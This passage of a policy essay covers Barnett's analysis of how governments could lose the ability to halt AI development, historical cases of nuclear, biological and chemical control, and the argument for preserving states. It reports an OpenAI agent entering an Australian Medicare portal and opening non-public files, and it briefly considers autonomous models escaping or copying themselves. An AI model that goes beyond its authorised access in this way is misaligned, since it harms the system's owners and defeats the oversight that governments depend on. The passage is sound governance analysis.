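| 60-fold | 1.7 years | 2.1 years |

A government with eight years could negotiate a treaty and build an inspectorate, but two years might not be enough to pass a law.

The range is so wide partly because the estimates measure different things. The 60-fold figure, from Barnett's colleague Aaron Scher, is for matching abilities that other models already have. That may be easier than reaching them for the first time, since developers can learn from the stronger models. If nobody trained stronger models, some of this progress might stop. The table's figures also depend on progress continuing at the same rate for years, which is not certain.

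### The regime in *The Closing Window*

Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley whose researchers think that superintelligent AI would probably cause human extinction and want governments to halt its development. In a paper he presented at a workshop of a major machine learning conference, he considers the narrower question of whether major governments could still stop further development if they came to believe it was unacceptably dangerous.

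Whether states can still regulate AI depends on how they would try. Barnett assumes a regime based on the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in total, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones alone. Anyone with more than the equivalent of sixteen H100s, a widely used AI chip, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. States would track the production of new chips, restrict research that undermines the limits, and inspect one another. People could keep using existing AI systems.

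The sixteen-chip limit helps enforce the ban. If each chip does about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, sixteen of them would have to run continuously for two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. But if better methods cut the computation needed for the same ability tenfold, they could produce an equally capable model in about ten weeks.

Barnett describes fifteen ways governments could lose the option of restraint. He puts them in four groups and judges how hard each would be to reverse.

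| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | States can't track existing chips; states can't track new production | Someone defeats the monitoring of chips |
| Training limits | Algorithms keep improving; new methods need far less training computation | Training spreads across many small sites; research restrictions fail | |
| Dangerous models | Someone develops one; someone releases one; an autonomous one gets loose | | |
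| Politics | | Society depends on AI or supports it; geopolitics changes | Companies gain influence; states refuse inspection; nobody enforces the rules |

The first hardware problem is unrecorded chips. Smuggled chips leave no sales records, and governments that expect a ban may stockpile chips or refuse to let rivals inspect those at military sites. New production is easier to track because new ways of making chips usually take decades to mature. If states stopped trusting the devices that monitor chips, they could still switch the chips off and let foreign inspectors confirm it, but they would also lose the benefits of existing AI.

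Limits on training computation fail when developers can reach the same ability with less, or can combine many sites that are each small enough to be allowed. Some models also become more capable when they run for longer, without extra training. Restrictions on research could slow these developments, and Barnett thinks such restrictions are more feasible because few people can advance the field. The restrictions would be much less effective if AI systems could do the research.

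The political developments that could put AI out of a regulator's reach range from the public enjoying it to a war between the United States and China, which would make negotiations nearly impossible. Barnett sees some hope in the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites even though they deeply distrusted each other.

The pathways also contribute to one another. According to Barnett, eight of the fifteen can directly lead to the development of a catastrophically dangerous model. By this he means a model that could cause a catastrophe itself, substantially help to build one that could, or be modified to do either.

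### Why training is easier to control than use

A leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. A regulator who wants to prevent training can look for enormous data centres. Once the model exists, the regulator has to watch every small cluster that could run it, and there are far more of those.

The model can also be copied. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Training already leaves many copies on different machines, and a developer could secretly keep one. Barnett says that even if every copy were gone, nobody knows how to prove it to a rival government. Plutonium is easier to account for because inspectors can weigh it and any theft leaves less behind.

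This is why he puts all three pathways involving dangerous models in the almost irreversible group. In the three-rate model, these pathways have a recovery rate of zero. A government could rebuild its agencies perfectly and still be unable to recall a model that thousands of people had downloaded.

Barnett finds no visible point of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or can tell what a model will be able to do before it is trained. Nobody can reliably measure whether a model is capable enough to set off dangerous AI development on its own. Because governments may discover a threshold only after crossing it, Barnett recommends acting early. He gives no probability or date for the loss of control. His argument better supports the weak version of the timing claim, that restraint merely becomes harder, than the strong version.

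### Company influence and the missing collapse

The influence of AI companies can last long enough to cause an irreversible loss. Barnett classes the influence itself as reversible, which is reasonable because voters can turn against an industry and legislators can change their minds. But if lobbying delays a law by three years, the computation needed for a given ability falls 27-fold at the slow rate and 216,000-fold at the fast one. Restraint might then be no easier even if the companies lost all their influence.

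Barnett's table also links company influence only to public attitudes and to states' refusal to accept inspection. Chip makers would worsen the hardware problem too if they persuaded a government to permit more exports. Barnett himself cites an example of chips spreading legally, the American decision in May 2026 to let ten Chinese firms buy one of Nvidia's advanced chips.

The paper defines the option to restrain AI as one that major governments would have if they came to believe restraint was necessary, and it assumes they would still have competent agencies to carry out the decision. It doesn't examine the collapse or decay of the state itself. A state that could no longer pay inspectors, or whose officials ignored orders, would fail at almost every part of the regime even if chips and algorithms didn't change. The fifteen pathways therefore leave out some of the ways governments could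 lose control. They also leave out ways governments could become more capable, such as AI that helps inspectors find hidden data centres.

### The Australian portal

Restraint also depends on knowing what AI systems are doing. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics and opened non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

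After a review of billions of runs, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, up to 54 days after it happened. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, 29 days later, on 10 September. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff found it about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent.

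The OpenAI agent that hacked Australia's Medicare web portal did little harm. The portal held aggregated statistics, OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" (Information Age, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). But the government's systems had missed the intrusion, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the investigation would examine why (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026).

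Tracking chips wouldn't have helped, because a register can show where a company's computers are but not that a program running on them has entered a foreign government's website. A legal duty to report incidents might have removed most of the 29 days between OpenAI's record and its email. It would not have shortened the 54 days before that, when the company itself may not have known, or the nine days the news took to move through the Australian government. If the agent had been copying itself to other computers instead of reading statistics, those three months would have given it a long time to spread.

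### An off switch

Barnett's recommendations are mostly preparations for restraint:

- *Track the chips.* Governments should find existing stockpiles, enforce export controls, and require new chips to report their location through a mechanism that owners can't turn off. Small users should rent computing power from large data centres instead of buying chips.
- *Keep production concentrated.* Export controls should stop chip-making equipment from spreading to countries that are unlikely to accept inspection.
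- *Develop monitoring.* Researchers need to build devices that can tell training from ordinary use and withstand tampering by a state.
- *Follow what AI can do.* Developers should have to report capabilities, incidents and stocks of chips, and the law should protect whistleblowers. Governments could add outside audits or permanent inspectors, like those at American nuclear plants.
- *Negotiate.* The United States and China should start exchanging information, which would build some of the trust that inspections require.

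Barnett and Scher had earlier proposed an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI work worldwide if a legitimate authority decides to. Building it wouldn't commit anyone to using it. They suggest several levels of intervention, and a first version might cover only the United States.

The off switch, as its proponents present it, is closer to a research programme than a design. They say it still lacks a detailed plan, and their questions include who should control it and whether an American president could lawfully halt AI development tomorrow. They acknowledge that false alarms could be costly and that somebody might use the switch to gain authoritarian power. They think shared international control would reduce that danger, but they still rate the risk of a lasting bad regime as moderate under their own plan and high under a race by the American government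 to dominate AI.

### How much depends on counting computation

Seven of the fifteen pathways, those in the hardware and training-limit groups, are ways a regime based on chips and computation could fail. Barnett admits that his measures matter less to governments that rely on legal liability or companies' own safety reports and accept a lower level of safety. Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and that a model trained at their computation limit in future may be much more capable than one trained at it today.

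Governments can restrain some AI without counting the operations used to train it. The American export controls that took Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market in 2026 worked because one identifiable company controlled the model. But this kind of control also depends on computation being scarce. If a few chips were enough to train such a model, officials would have to deal with thousands of developers instead of a handful.

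Slower progress would help, but less than one might expect. If the computation needed for a given ability fell by only a third each year, a thousand-fold reduction would take seventeen years. Governments could use that time to test their monitoring and learn which abilities are dangerous. But chips would keep spreading to more countries and owners, and developers outside the United States and China would have longer to catch up, so a treaty would need more signatories. A slowdown would also weaken the case for expensive restrictions, since the public would pay for them for longer while the danger stayed remote.

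### Acting early when the rules may be wrong

Regulators who act early face Collingridge's dilemma, because they have to choose rules before they know what the harm will look like. For AI, a 2023 US executive order required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵, and Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10²⁴. These rules do different things, but they also reflect quite different guesses about where danger begins.

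A rule that may be wrong can still be worth having if it is cheap. Suppose a register of chips costs $1 billion a year for ten years, and there is a 5 per cent chance that governments will one day need to restrain AI and succeed only because they have the register. It is then worth its cost if that success is worth more than $200 billion. If there is also a 60 per cent chance that bad design makes the register useless, the success must be worth more than $500 billion. Both figures are small compared with the harm from a catastrophe that kills millions of people. A ban on large training runs would cost far more, so this argument supports it much less strongly.

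Some early rules also do harm that is hard to undo. If small buyers can only rent computing power, a few large companies will own nearly all of it and have more influence over the next rule. A government could use a location device that nobody can switch off to find its critics as well as smugglers. Barnett's case for acting now is strongest for registers, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, which carry less of this risk and which a legislature can repeal.

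Any numerical limit also needs frequent revision. The new American policy on DNA calls for a review at least every four years. If an AI law set the same schedule, and the computation needed for a dangerous ability fell by two-thirds each year, a limit that was right at first would be 81 times too high after four years.

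## What happened when states were tested with dangerous technology in hand

Governments have been trying to control nuclear, chemical and biological weapons for more than eighty years, and several have lost control of something in that time. Most of the known cases do not fit the claim that states usually lose capacity before the most destructive capabilities arrive, because they did not begin with a weakened state that then faced a weapon it could no longer restrain.

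### Rules that came after the bomb

The United States exploded the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act a year later. The act made the government the only lawful owner of fissile material and put a civilian commission in charge of it. Information about making bombs was secret unless the commission released it. Congress could be this strict because the government had paid for the whole industry and few companies stood to lose much.

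The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 did little to stop other countries from building nuclear weapons. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, had already given the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb. The Act also barred the United States from sharing nuclear weapons information with Britain, whose scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project, but Britain tested its own bomb in 1952.

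In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity. No great power could veto the punishment of a state that cheated, and the United States would give up its bombs once the system worked. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, so each side was asking the other to take the risk. The plan had failed by the end of the year, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

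States may never have had a real chance to regulate the bomb during those three years. Only one state had it, and that state was offering to give it up, but Stalin had ordered an all-out effort in August 1945 to build a Soviet bomb.

Weaker controls came later. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which began work in 1957, promotes civilian nuclear power and checks that nobody diverts its materials to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 came 23 years after the first bomb. It let the five states that had already tested bombs keep them, while all other members promised never to acquire any and accepted IAEA inspections.

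Many people expected nuclear weapons to spread quickly. In March 1963, President Kennedy told reporters he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975 (Kennedy, 1963, *The President's News Conference*). He thought a president in the 1970s might face as many as 25. By 1975 there were about seven, counting India, which had exploded one device, and Israel, which has never admitted having any. Today there are nine, with about 12,187 warheads between them (Kristensen and Korda, 2026, *World nuclear forces*).

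Kennedy said this would happen "unless we are successful", and he was defending his efforts to get a ban on nuclear tests, so the low number of nuclear powers today doesn't prove him wrong. The treaty probably helped, but so did American promises to defend allies, which left West Germany and Japan with less need for bombs. American pressure also stopped programmes in South Korea and Taiwan. All these measures benefited from fissile material being a good chokepoint, and nobody can say how many nuclear powers there would be if it were easy to make.

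The inspections also had a serious gap, because IAEA inspectors checked only what governments declared. Iraq ran a secret bomb programme for years, partly at a site the inspectors visited regularly, and they learned its extent only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The IAEA agreed on a stronger inspection protocol in 1997, but states can still decline to sign it. North Korea joined the treaty, left it in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

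Control of biological weapons was weaker still. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans them but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to write the convention and had the capacity to restrain the technology, but it then used that capacity to secretly expand its own weapons programme, which grew to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat.

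### Complacency in a strong state

The American government was slow to protect nuclear material even at home. Bunn writes in *Beyond Crises* that the Atomic Energy Commission set no security rules for private companies holding weapons-usable material until 1970. It assumed they would guard anything so valuable. Official reports from the period include a photograph of 48 kilograms of highly enriched uranium sitting unguarded on a trolley at an airport. A reprocessing plant at West Valley, New York, had enough plutonium for many bombs but only one guard during the day and none at night.

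Hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium seemed to be missing from a plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania, in the mid-1960s. Bunn thinks the plant's managers probably stole a large amount for Israel, though he doubts anyone will ever be certain. Nuclear material records were too poor to answer many such questions. In 1996 the Department of Energy listed 2.8 tonnes of plutonium as unaccounted for, and a later report listed 3.2 tonnes of highly enriched uranium. Bunn believes most of this was waste or bookkeeping error.

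He considers complacency a bigger cause of poor nuclear security than political turmoil. In his account, security hardly changes for years, improves suddenly after a shock, and then begins to slip. Palestinian gunmen attacked Israeli athletes at the Munich Olympics in 1972, and the commission tightened its rules in 1973. The Department of Energy spent about $1.5 billion on physical security after a review in 1985, but within a few years its budgets were falling again. The attacks of September 11, 2001 led to another round of improvements.

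Security slipped like this repeatedly in the United States, the richest country in the world, and each time the government restored it fairly quickly after a shock. But most of those shocks were attacks on other targets with guns, bombs or aircraft, and none was the theft of a nuclear weapon.

### The Soviet collapse

The collapse of the Soviet Union in December 1991 is the best test of what happens when a state fails while holding weapons of mass destruction. About 35,000 nuclear weapons remained at thousands of sites, according to *What Happened to the Soviet Superpower's Nuclear Arsenal?* (Allison, 2012). That month Dick Cheney, then the American defence secretary, said on television that if the Soviets had 25,000 weapons and kept control of 99 per cent, an excellent result, 250 would still be loose.

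Thirty years after the Soviet Union collapsed, Allison (2021) reported in *Good News from the Russian Front* that no Soviet nuclear weapon had turned up outside Russian control. If even one weapon in 10,000 had gone missing, three or four would be at large. Unless someone has hidden one, the people guarding the arsenal did far better than Dick Cheney, the US defense secretary in 1991, thought possible.

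The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation's *Controlling Soviet/Russian Nuclear Weapons in Times of Instability* summarises research by Nikolai Sokov, who found that the authorities nearly lost control of nuclear weapons or material several times between 1990 and 1992. In one incident, as Bunn retells it, troops wanted to fly nuclear weapons out before armed gangs could seize them, and they used cannon fire to dig a trench in the runway and frighten off a crowd.

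The roughly 22,000 tactical weapons, which had shorter ranges and were sometimes small enough to fit in a duffel bag, would have been the most useful to terrorists. About 14,000 of them were outside Russia. The military moved these back by truck, train and aircraft, mostly by the end of 1992. The withdrawal had begun before the Soviet Union collapsed. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported in August that Moscow had quietly started removing tactical weapons from restive republics in 1990.

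Another 3,200 strategic warheads, most of them on long-range missiles, remained in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. Belarus gave up its warheads with little trouble, and the last warhead left Kazakhstan in April 1995. Ukraine hesitated to give up its own because it feared Russia. Keeping them would have made it the third-largest nuclear power on paper, but Moscow had the launch codes. Konstantin Morozov, Ukraine's defence minister at the time, later said that his country had no way to keep the weapons safe.

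In January 1994 Ukraine agreed to send its nuclear warheads to Russia in return for fuel for its power stations and American and Russian assurances of its independence and territorial integrity. All the warheads had left by the end of 1996. The political scientist John Mearsheimer had warned in 1993 that nuclear weapons were the only reliable way to deter Russian aggression against Ukraine. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and began a full-scale invasion in 2022. It is uncertain whether the warheads would have prevented this, but the next government asked to give up such weapons will know what happened to Ukraine.

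### Stolen and forgotten material

Bomb material was much harder to secure than bombs. The Soviet system had relied on a police state to deter thieves, and when that state disappeared, many storage sites had little other protection. A Russian military investigator said that potatoes were better guarded than the uranium a naval officer stole in 1993. In the first significant case, according to Potter and Sokova (2002), an employee at Podolsk stole about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium over five months in 1992. *Fissile Material Trafficking in the Newly Independent States (NIS) 1991-2001* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2001) counts 13 confirmed thefts or diversions in that decade. In five of them, the material had left the former Soviet Union before anyone recovered it.

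Most of the larger nuclear thefts Bunn lists date from 1992 to 1995 and involved Russian facilities, so his claim that the known thefts did not take place in the midst of political turmoil holds only if turmoil means coups and street fighting. In July 1994 the American embassy in Moscow warned that staff at two former Soviet weapons laboratories had gone three months without pay, according to a cable published by the National Security Archive (2014). At least one loss may also have occurred during actual fighting. A store of highly enriched uranium reportedly vanished from a research institute in Abkhazia, a breakaway part of Georgia, between 1992 and 1997, and Zaitseva and Steinhausler say that nobody knows where it went.

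Nobody knows how much weapon-usable nuclear material is missing. In *Estimating the Amount of Nuclear Weapon-usable Material Outside Government Control*, Stanev and Fetter found 21 reported seizures between 1992 and 2015, totalling just under 20 kilograms. If police seize a fraction *t* of all stolen material, the amount still missing is 20 × (1 − *t*)/*t* kilograms, which is 180 kilograms if they seize a tenth and 60 if they seize a quarter. To guess *t*, Stanev and Fetter looked at illegal drugs, ivory, smuggled guns and stolen art, where police recover about 6 to 45 per cent. Combining several methods, they estimate that 90 to 250 kilograms remain outside government control, enough for up to ten weapons.

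The answer depends heavily on that comparison. If the fraction seized is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, there is an even chance that less than 20 kilograms is missing. Employees who steal uranium without a buyer may be easier to catch than heroin dealers, but uranium taken by the most competent thieves would never be seized and so would not be counted.

Some material was still in place, but the government had lost track of it. In 1993 Vitaly Mette, who ran a metal plant in Ust-Kamenogorsk, Kazakhstan, told the American diplomat Andy Weber that he had about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium to sell. It was left over from a submarine project that ended in 1981, and Moscow had apparently forgotten about it, according to RFE/RL's *Project Sapphire*. Kazakh officials found it only in 1992, while checking what the Soviet government had left behind, according to Air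 & Space Forces Magazine's *Project Sapphire*. When Weber visited, an old padlock secured the building.

President Nazarbayev agreed to let the Americans take the uranium. In October and November 1994 a team of 31 spent four weeks packing it into 448 containers, and military aircraft flew it to the United States. The final weight was 581 kilograms, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Ulba Metallurgical Plant*. The team also found crates of beryllium, a metal used in nuclear warheads, addressed to Tehran but never sent. Iranian agents were looking for nuclear material in Central Asia at the time, so it mattered a good deal that Mette had approached an American.

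### How much depended on a strong state outside

Project Sapphire was part of the Nunn-Lugar programme, named after the two senators who persuaded Congress to pay for securing and dismantling Soviet weapons. The programme's totals up to May 2013 come from the *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013), issued by DTRA, the American defence agency that managed the programme, and from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2022).

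| | Stock around 1994 | Done by May 2013 | Target for 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear warheads deactivated | 13,300 | 7,616 | 9,265 |
| Intercontinental missiles destroyed | 1,473 | 926 | 1,288 |
| Missile submarines destroyed | 48 | 33 | 40 |
| Chemical agent destroyed (tonnes) | 39,986 | 4,128 | 5,477 |
| Biological laboratories secured | not given | 47 | 82 |

The programme also found civilian work for more than 22,000 weapons scientists. Russia destroyed most of its chemical agent outside the programme. International inspectors could confirm the destruction only of what Russia had declared, and in September 2017 they confirmed that this stock was gone. Less than six months later, somebody used a Russian-designed nerve agent in Salisbury, England, and the British government blamed Russian military intelligence.

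Allison calls Nunn-Lugar, which cost $20 billion over twenty years, the most cost-effective item in the American defence budget. He helped run the policy as an assistant secretary of defence, so he has reason to rate it highly. But he also gives much of the credit to Russian officials and to scientists and guards who did their duty when the state could barely pay them.

American help mattered least for the tactical weapons. The last of them left Ukraine in May 1992, a month before the American and Russian presidents signed the agreement that allowed Nunn-Lugar projects to begin in Russia. President George H. W. Bush had encouraged the withdrawal by announcing in September 1991 that he would bring most American tactical weapons home, but Soviet and Russian troops moved the warheads. They could do so because the old state's nuclear forces still obeyed orders after the rest of it had collapsed.

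Removing Ukraine's strategic warheads probably required both Russia and the United States. Russia had the codes and threatened trouble if Ukraine tried to replace them, while the United States offered money and a relationship that a non-nuclear Ukraine badly wanted. American help was close to essential for dealing with loose nuclear material. Kazakhstan could have guarded the uranium in Ust-Kamenogorsk better, but without that help, its only obvious way to get rid of it was to send it to Russia, where stores were being robbed.

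Repair was slow even with help from a rich country. American officials and Russian security services distrusted each other, and George W. Bush's administration began by cutting the programme. Allison writes that after thirteen years the work of securing Russia's weapons and material was only half done. If the same fraction of the remaining work were finished each year, a site would wait about nineteen years on average. This figure is one of the few clues to the rebuilding rate in the three-rate model. Russia refused to renew the main agreement in 2012, and most of the remaining cooperation ended after it annexed Crimea.

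The rebuilding rate therefore depends partly on the condition of other states. If the United States had been in similar trouble in 1991, nobody else would have had both the money and the motive to do as much.

### South Africa

South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons while the government was still in full control of them. It had built six simple uranium bombs by 1989, when F. W. de Klerk became president and decided to end the programme. Technicians dismantled the bombs, and the country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. De Klerk revealed the programme in March 1993, about a year before the first election in which all South Africans could vote.

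The government had less use for the bombs once Cuban troops agreed to leave Angola and the Cold War ended, and it wanted other countries to stop treating South Africa as an outcast. Many people suspect it also didn't want to leave nuclear weapons to a black government. Whatever the motive, the timing spared the new government from having to find out who controlled an arsenal during a transfer of power, when uncertainty about that would have been dangerous.

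But South Africa kept the uranium, and hundreds of kilograms were still at the Pelindaba nuclear site when two armed teams attacked it in 2007. As Bunn describes it, one team got through a 10,000-volt fence, disabled the alarms, shot a worker in the emergency control centre and left without meeting any of the site's guards. The attackers didn't take any uranium, and their purpose remains unclear. Dismantling the bombs removed the most dangerous objects in a few years, but the new government will have to guard the uranium for as long as the material exists.

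### What the Japanese police knew about Aum Shinrikyo

Japan in the early 1990s had a rich, stable government and very little crime. It nevertheless failed to stop a religious group, Aum Shinrikyo, from making nerve gas and using it twice. The police had a good deal to go on:

- *November 1989.* A lawyer who was working against Aum disappeared from his home in Yokohama with his wife and baby son. There was an Aum badge in the flat. The police treated them as missing persons and didn't find their bodies until September 1995.
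- *June 1994.* Sarin, a nerve agent, killed seven people in the city of Matsumoto, where Aum was fighting a lawsuit. The police suspected a resident who had reported the attack, although it had left his own wife in a coma. She died in 2008.
- *July 1994.* People living near Aum's compound in the village of Kamikuishiki complained of foul fumes.
- *November 1994.* A police laboratory found a chemical left over from sarin in soil from near the compound. A newspaper published the finding on 1 January 1995, and Aum began destroying its stock.
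- *March 1995.* The police planned to raid the group on 22 March. Members released sarin on the Tokyo subway on 20 March, killing 13 people and injuring thousands.

Four months passed between the soil test and the subway attack. Four different police forces had jurisdiction over the family's murder, the Matsumoto attack, the compound and the subway. The largest, the Tokyo police, joined the investigation only after an abduction in the city in February 1995. Officials were also wary of investigating a registered religion, because the pre-war government had persecuted religious groups. No Japanese law specifically banned making sarin, and the police had to learn from the army how to protect themselves against it.

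More than two thousand officers searched Aum's buildings within days of the attack. Parliament banned sarin in April, and a court ordered the group's dissolution as a religious corporation in October. Japan had the capacity to investigate Aum all along, and it acted within weeks once the attack made it willing.

The police work was good enough because Aum was bad at making weapons. The group had wealthy backers, trained chemists and a factory built to produce sarin by the tonne, but the sarin in the subway was impure and members released it by poking holes in plastic bags. Aum also tried to spread anthrax in Tokyo in 1993, but used a harmless vaccine strain. The police didn't learn of that attempt until after the subway attack. If the strain had been lethal and the group had known how to spread it, the same police work would have allowed a catastrophe.

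### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s for a company that helped develop centrifuges for enriching uranium. He left in 1975 with centrifuge designs and the names of suppliers, and used them to build Pakistan's enrichment plant. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, later said that the authorities had let Khan go because the CIA wanted to watch him.

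From about 1987 Khan and his associates sold centrifuge technology to Iran, and later to North Korea and Libya. Libya also received a bomb design. The parts came from ordinary engineering firms in several countries, including Malaysia, Turkey and South Africa. The network lasted until October 2003, when American, British, German and Italian officials intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya gave up its programme two months later. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, and President Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Pakistan never let foreign investigators question him.

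Musharraf maintained that Khan had acted without the government's knowledge. That is hard to believe about the sales to North Korea, which was supplying Pakistan with missiles in the same period and received some of the equipment on Pakistani military aircraft. Khan directed Pakistan's most secret programme and exported its technology for more than fifteen years while the army guarded it. Either the army did not notice or some of its leaders allowed the exports, but nobody has shown exactly who approved what.

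Pakistan kept its own bombs secure throughout, as far as anyone knows. Bunn cites an argument that decades of political turmoil never seriously threatened its control of them. He is less comfortable because of well-organised attacks on the army's headquarters and a naval base, apparently with help from insiders. The Khan case shows that a state can guard its weapons and still spread the means of making them. Other governments were also slow to act. The United States needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan during the 1980s, and certified every year until 1990 that Pakistan had no bomb.

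### The order of events in each case

| Case | When capacity or will was missing | What the state rebuilt |
|---|---|---|
| United States, from 1945 | On arrival: there were no rules for the first bomb, and few for private stocks until 1970 | A national law within about a year, an international treaty after 23 years |
| Soviet biological weapons, 1972–1992 | Throughout: the government chose to develop them | Russia admitted the programme in 1992 but kept its military laboratories closed to foreign inspectors |
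| Soviet nuclear arsenal, 1990–1992 | More than forty years after arrival | Control of weapons within a few years, security of material much more slowly |
| South Africa, 1989–1994 | The state never lost control of its bombs | Nothing needed for the bombs, but guards later failed to protect the uranium site |
| Japan, 1989–1995 | While Aum was acquiring sarin: police had the means but didn't use them | New laws and an effective investigation within weeks |
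| Pakistan, about 1987–2004 | While and after it acquired the bomb: officials missed or allowed the exports | Stricter export controls, after foreign governments exposed the network |

In these cases, no state that had been able to restrain a technology collapsed before the technology arrived. The Soviet state held nuclear weapons for four decades before it failed. This is weaker evidence against the timing claim than it appears, because only a well-organised state could build a nuclear weapon, so the difficulty of building one partly determined the order of events. A capability developed at a university or a company does not depend on a well-organised state in this way.

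The cases offer more evidence on premise 3, that states regain capacity more slowly than they lose it. Japan recovered its political will within days, whereas Russia's nuclear stores took well over a decade to repair, even with American funding. Americans lost interest in nuclear security several times and regained it after each shock. The cases support the premise fairly well for guards, fences and accounts, but poorly for political will.

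### Gaps in the record

Six cases are too few to calculate a rate from, and they aren't independent. The United States was involved in most of them as regulator, funder or ally, so its choices shaped many of the outcomes. A different decision in Washington in 1991 might have changed several at once.

Nuclear control was also easier because fissile material is scarce. If Russia's guards had been protecting a virus that thieves could grow, stealing a gram would have been as bad as stealing a kilogram. Aum needed no rare material, and its case is the only one of the six in which people outside any government used a weapon of mass destruction. It also most resembles the case in Huemer's argument for the state, and the police arrived after Aum's second attack.

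Much of the evidence comes from people who kept control or helped others to keep it. *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (Sokolski and Tertrais, 2013) describes further upheavals in nuclear states. France exploded a nuclear device in Algeria in 1961 during a coup attempt by generals, after somebody had driven its core across the desert in a small Citroën. China fired a missile with a live warhead across its own territory during the Cultural Revolution. Bunn points out that in most such cases nobody knows in detail how close the government came to losing control. The officials involved have little reason to publicise a near miss, and a thief who got away has no reason to reveal the theft.

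Most importantly, none of these cases combines a cheap, very destructive capability with a loss of capacity in many states at once. Japan had a working police force that could break up Aum as soon as it decided to. The Soviet Union had collapsed, but its warheads could be returned to Russia, and the United States could help pay to secure them. If a lethal virus became easy to make while most large states were in the condition of Russia in 1993, no country would be able to help as the United States did, and there would be no stock of rare material to fly out.

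## Whether preserving states is the safer default

When the Soviet Union dissolved, fifteen states immediately took its place, and one of them took charge of the warheads. No modern country has done what anarchists propose, which is to deliberately dissolve the state and put nothing in its place. The preservation claim gives anarchists a reason to wait, because nobody knows which destructive capabilities will come, and people who dissolve a state may be unable to restore it in time.

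### The Burkean argument

The conservative version of this claim comes from Edmund Burke, the British politician who attacked the French Revolution in 1790. He argued that old institutions reflect more experience than any one generation could gain, so people should be very cautious about pulling down one that has served them tolerably well for ages. Governments do many things that nobody planned or could list. A ministry that exists to help farmers may also be the only body that would notice a new cattle disease, and reformers who abolished it might discover this only after the disease had spread.

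Liberal Currents' *Anarchism*, an essay addressed to market anarchists, similarly appeals to experience. It argues that liberal democracies top almost every index of well-being, while anarchy is either untried or has existed only in pockets. But these indices compare states with other states, so they can't show that a liberal democracy would do better than an untried arrangement. They are even weaker evidence about weapons that haven't been built yet.

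Huemer's *The Problem of Political Authority* (2013) warns against a bias in favour of whatever social system people already have. The Burkean argument is open to this charge because it would defend a stateless society equally well. If people had lived peacefully without governments for three centuries, the argument would count against founding one, even to guard against engineered plagues. It is also strongest for dangers that states have faced before. Governments have used quarantine for centuries, but they have very little experience with machines that print DNA.

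The argument is a good reason to make any changes to a system piece by piece and watch what happens, but someone could do that and still abolish most of a government over a century. Burke himself thought that a state needs some means of change to preserve itself.

### Keeping the choice open

A better argument for preserving states doesn't depend on how well they have done. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of wilderness when its value was uncertain. They showed that if development can't be undone and people will learn more later, leaving the land alone has an extra value, called option value, because people can then use what they learn.

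The same reasoning applies to dissolving a state. Suppose, with invented figures, that a stateless society would have 10 more units of well-being than the present one in each of two generations. At the end of the first generation, people will learn whether a certain weapon is possible. There is a 20 per cent chance that it is. If so, a stateless society will lose 100 units, while a state would prevent the whole loss.

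- *Dissolve the state now, for good.* People gain 20 units over the two generations but have a 20 per cent chance of losing 100, so the expected gain is zero.
- *Keep it for good.* The gain is also zero.
- *Keep it for one generation, then decide.* People give up the first 10 units. There is an 80 per cent chance that the weapon is impossible, and they then dissolve the state and gain 10. The expected gain is 8.

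Waiting is better here because dissolution is permanent. If people could dissolve the state now and be sure of restoring it as soon as the weapon proved possible, their expected gain would be 18. If restoration might fail, the expected gain is 18 multiplied by the chance that it succeeds, so dissolving now is better than waiting if that chance is above 44 per cent.

The example also assumes that people who wait will be able to dissolve the state later, which nobody has tested. Officials and soldiers have reasons to resist, and they would be harder to overcome if machines replaced the soldiers who might have refused orders, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. If a later attempt at dissolution had an even chance of success, waiting would be worth 4 units instead of 8, and dissolving now would be better if restoration worked more than 22 per cent of the time. The option-value argument therefore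 holds only if restoring a state is considerably harder than dissolving one.

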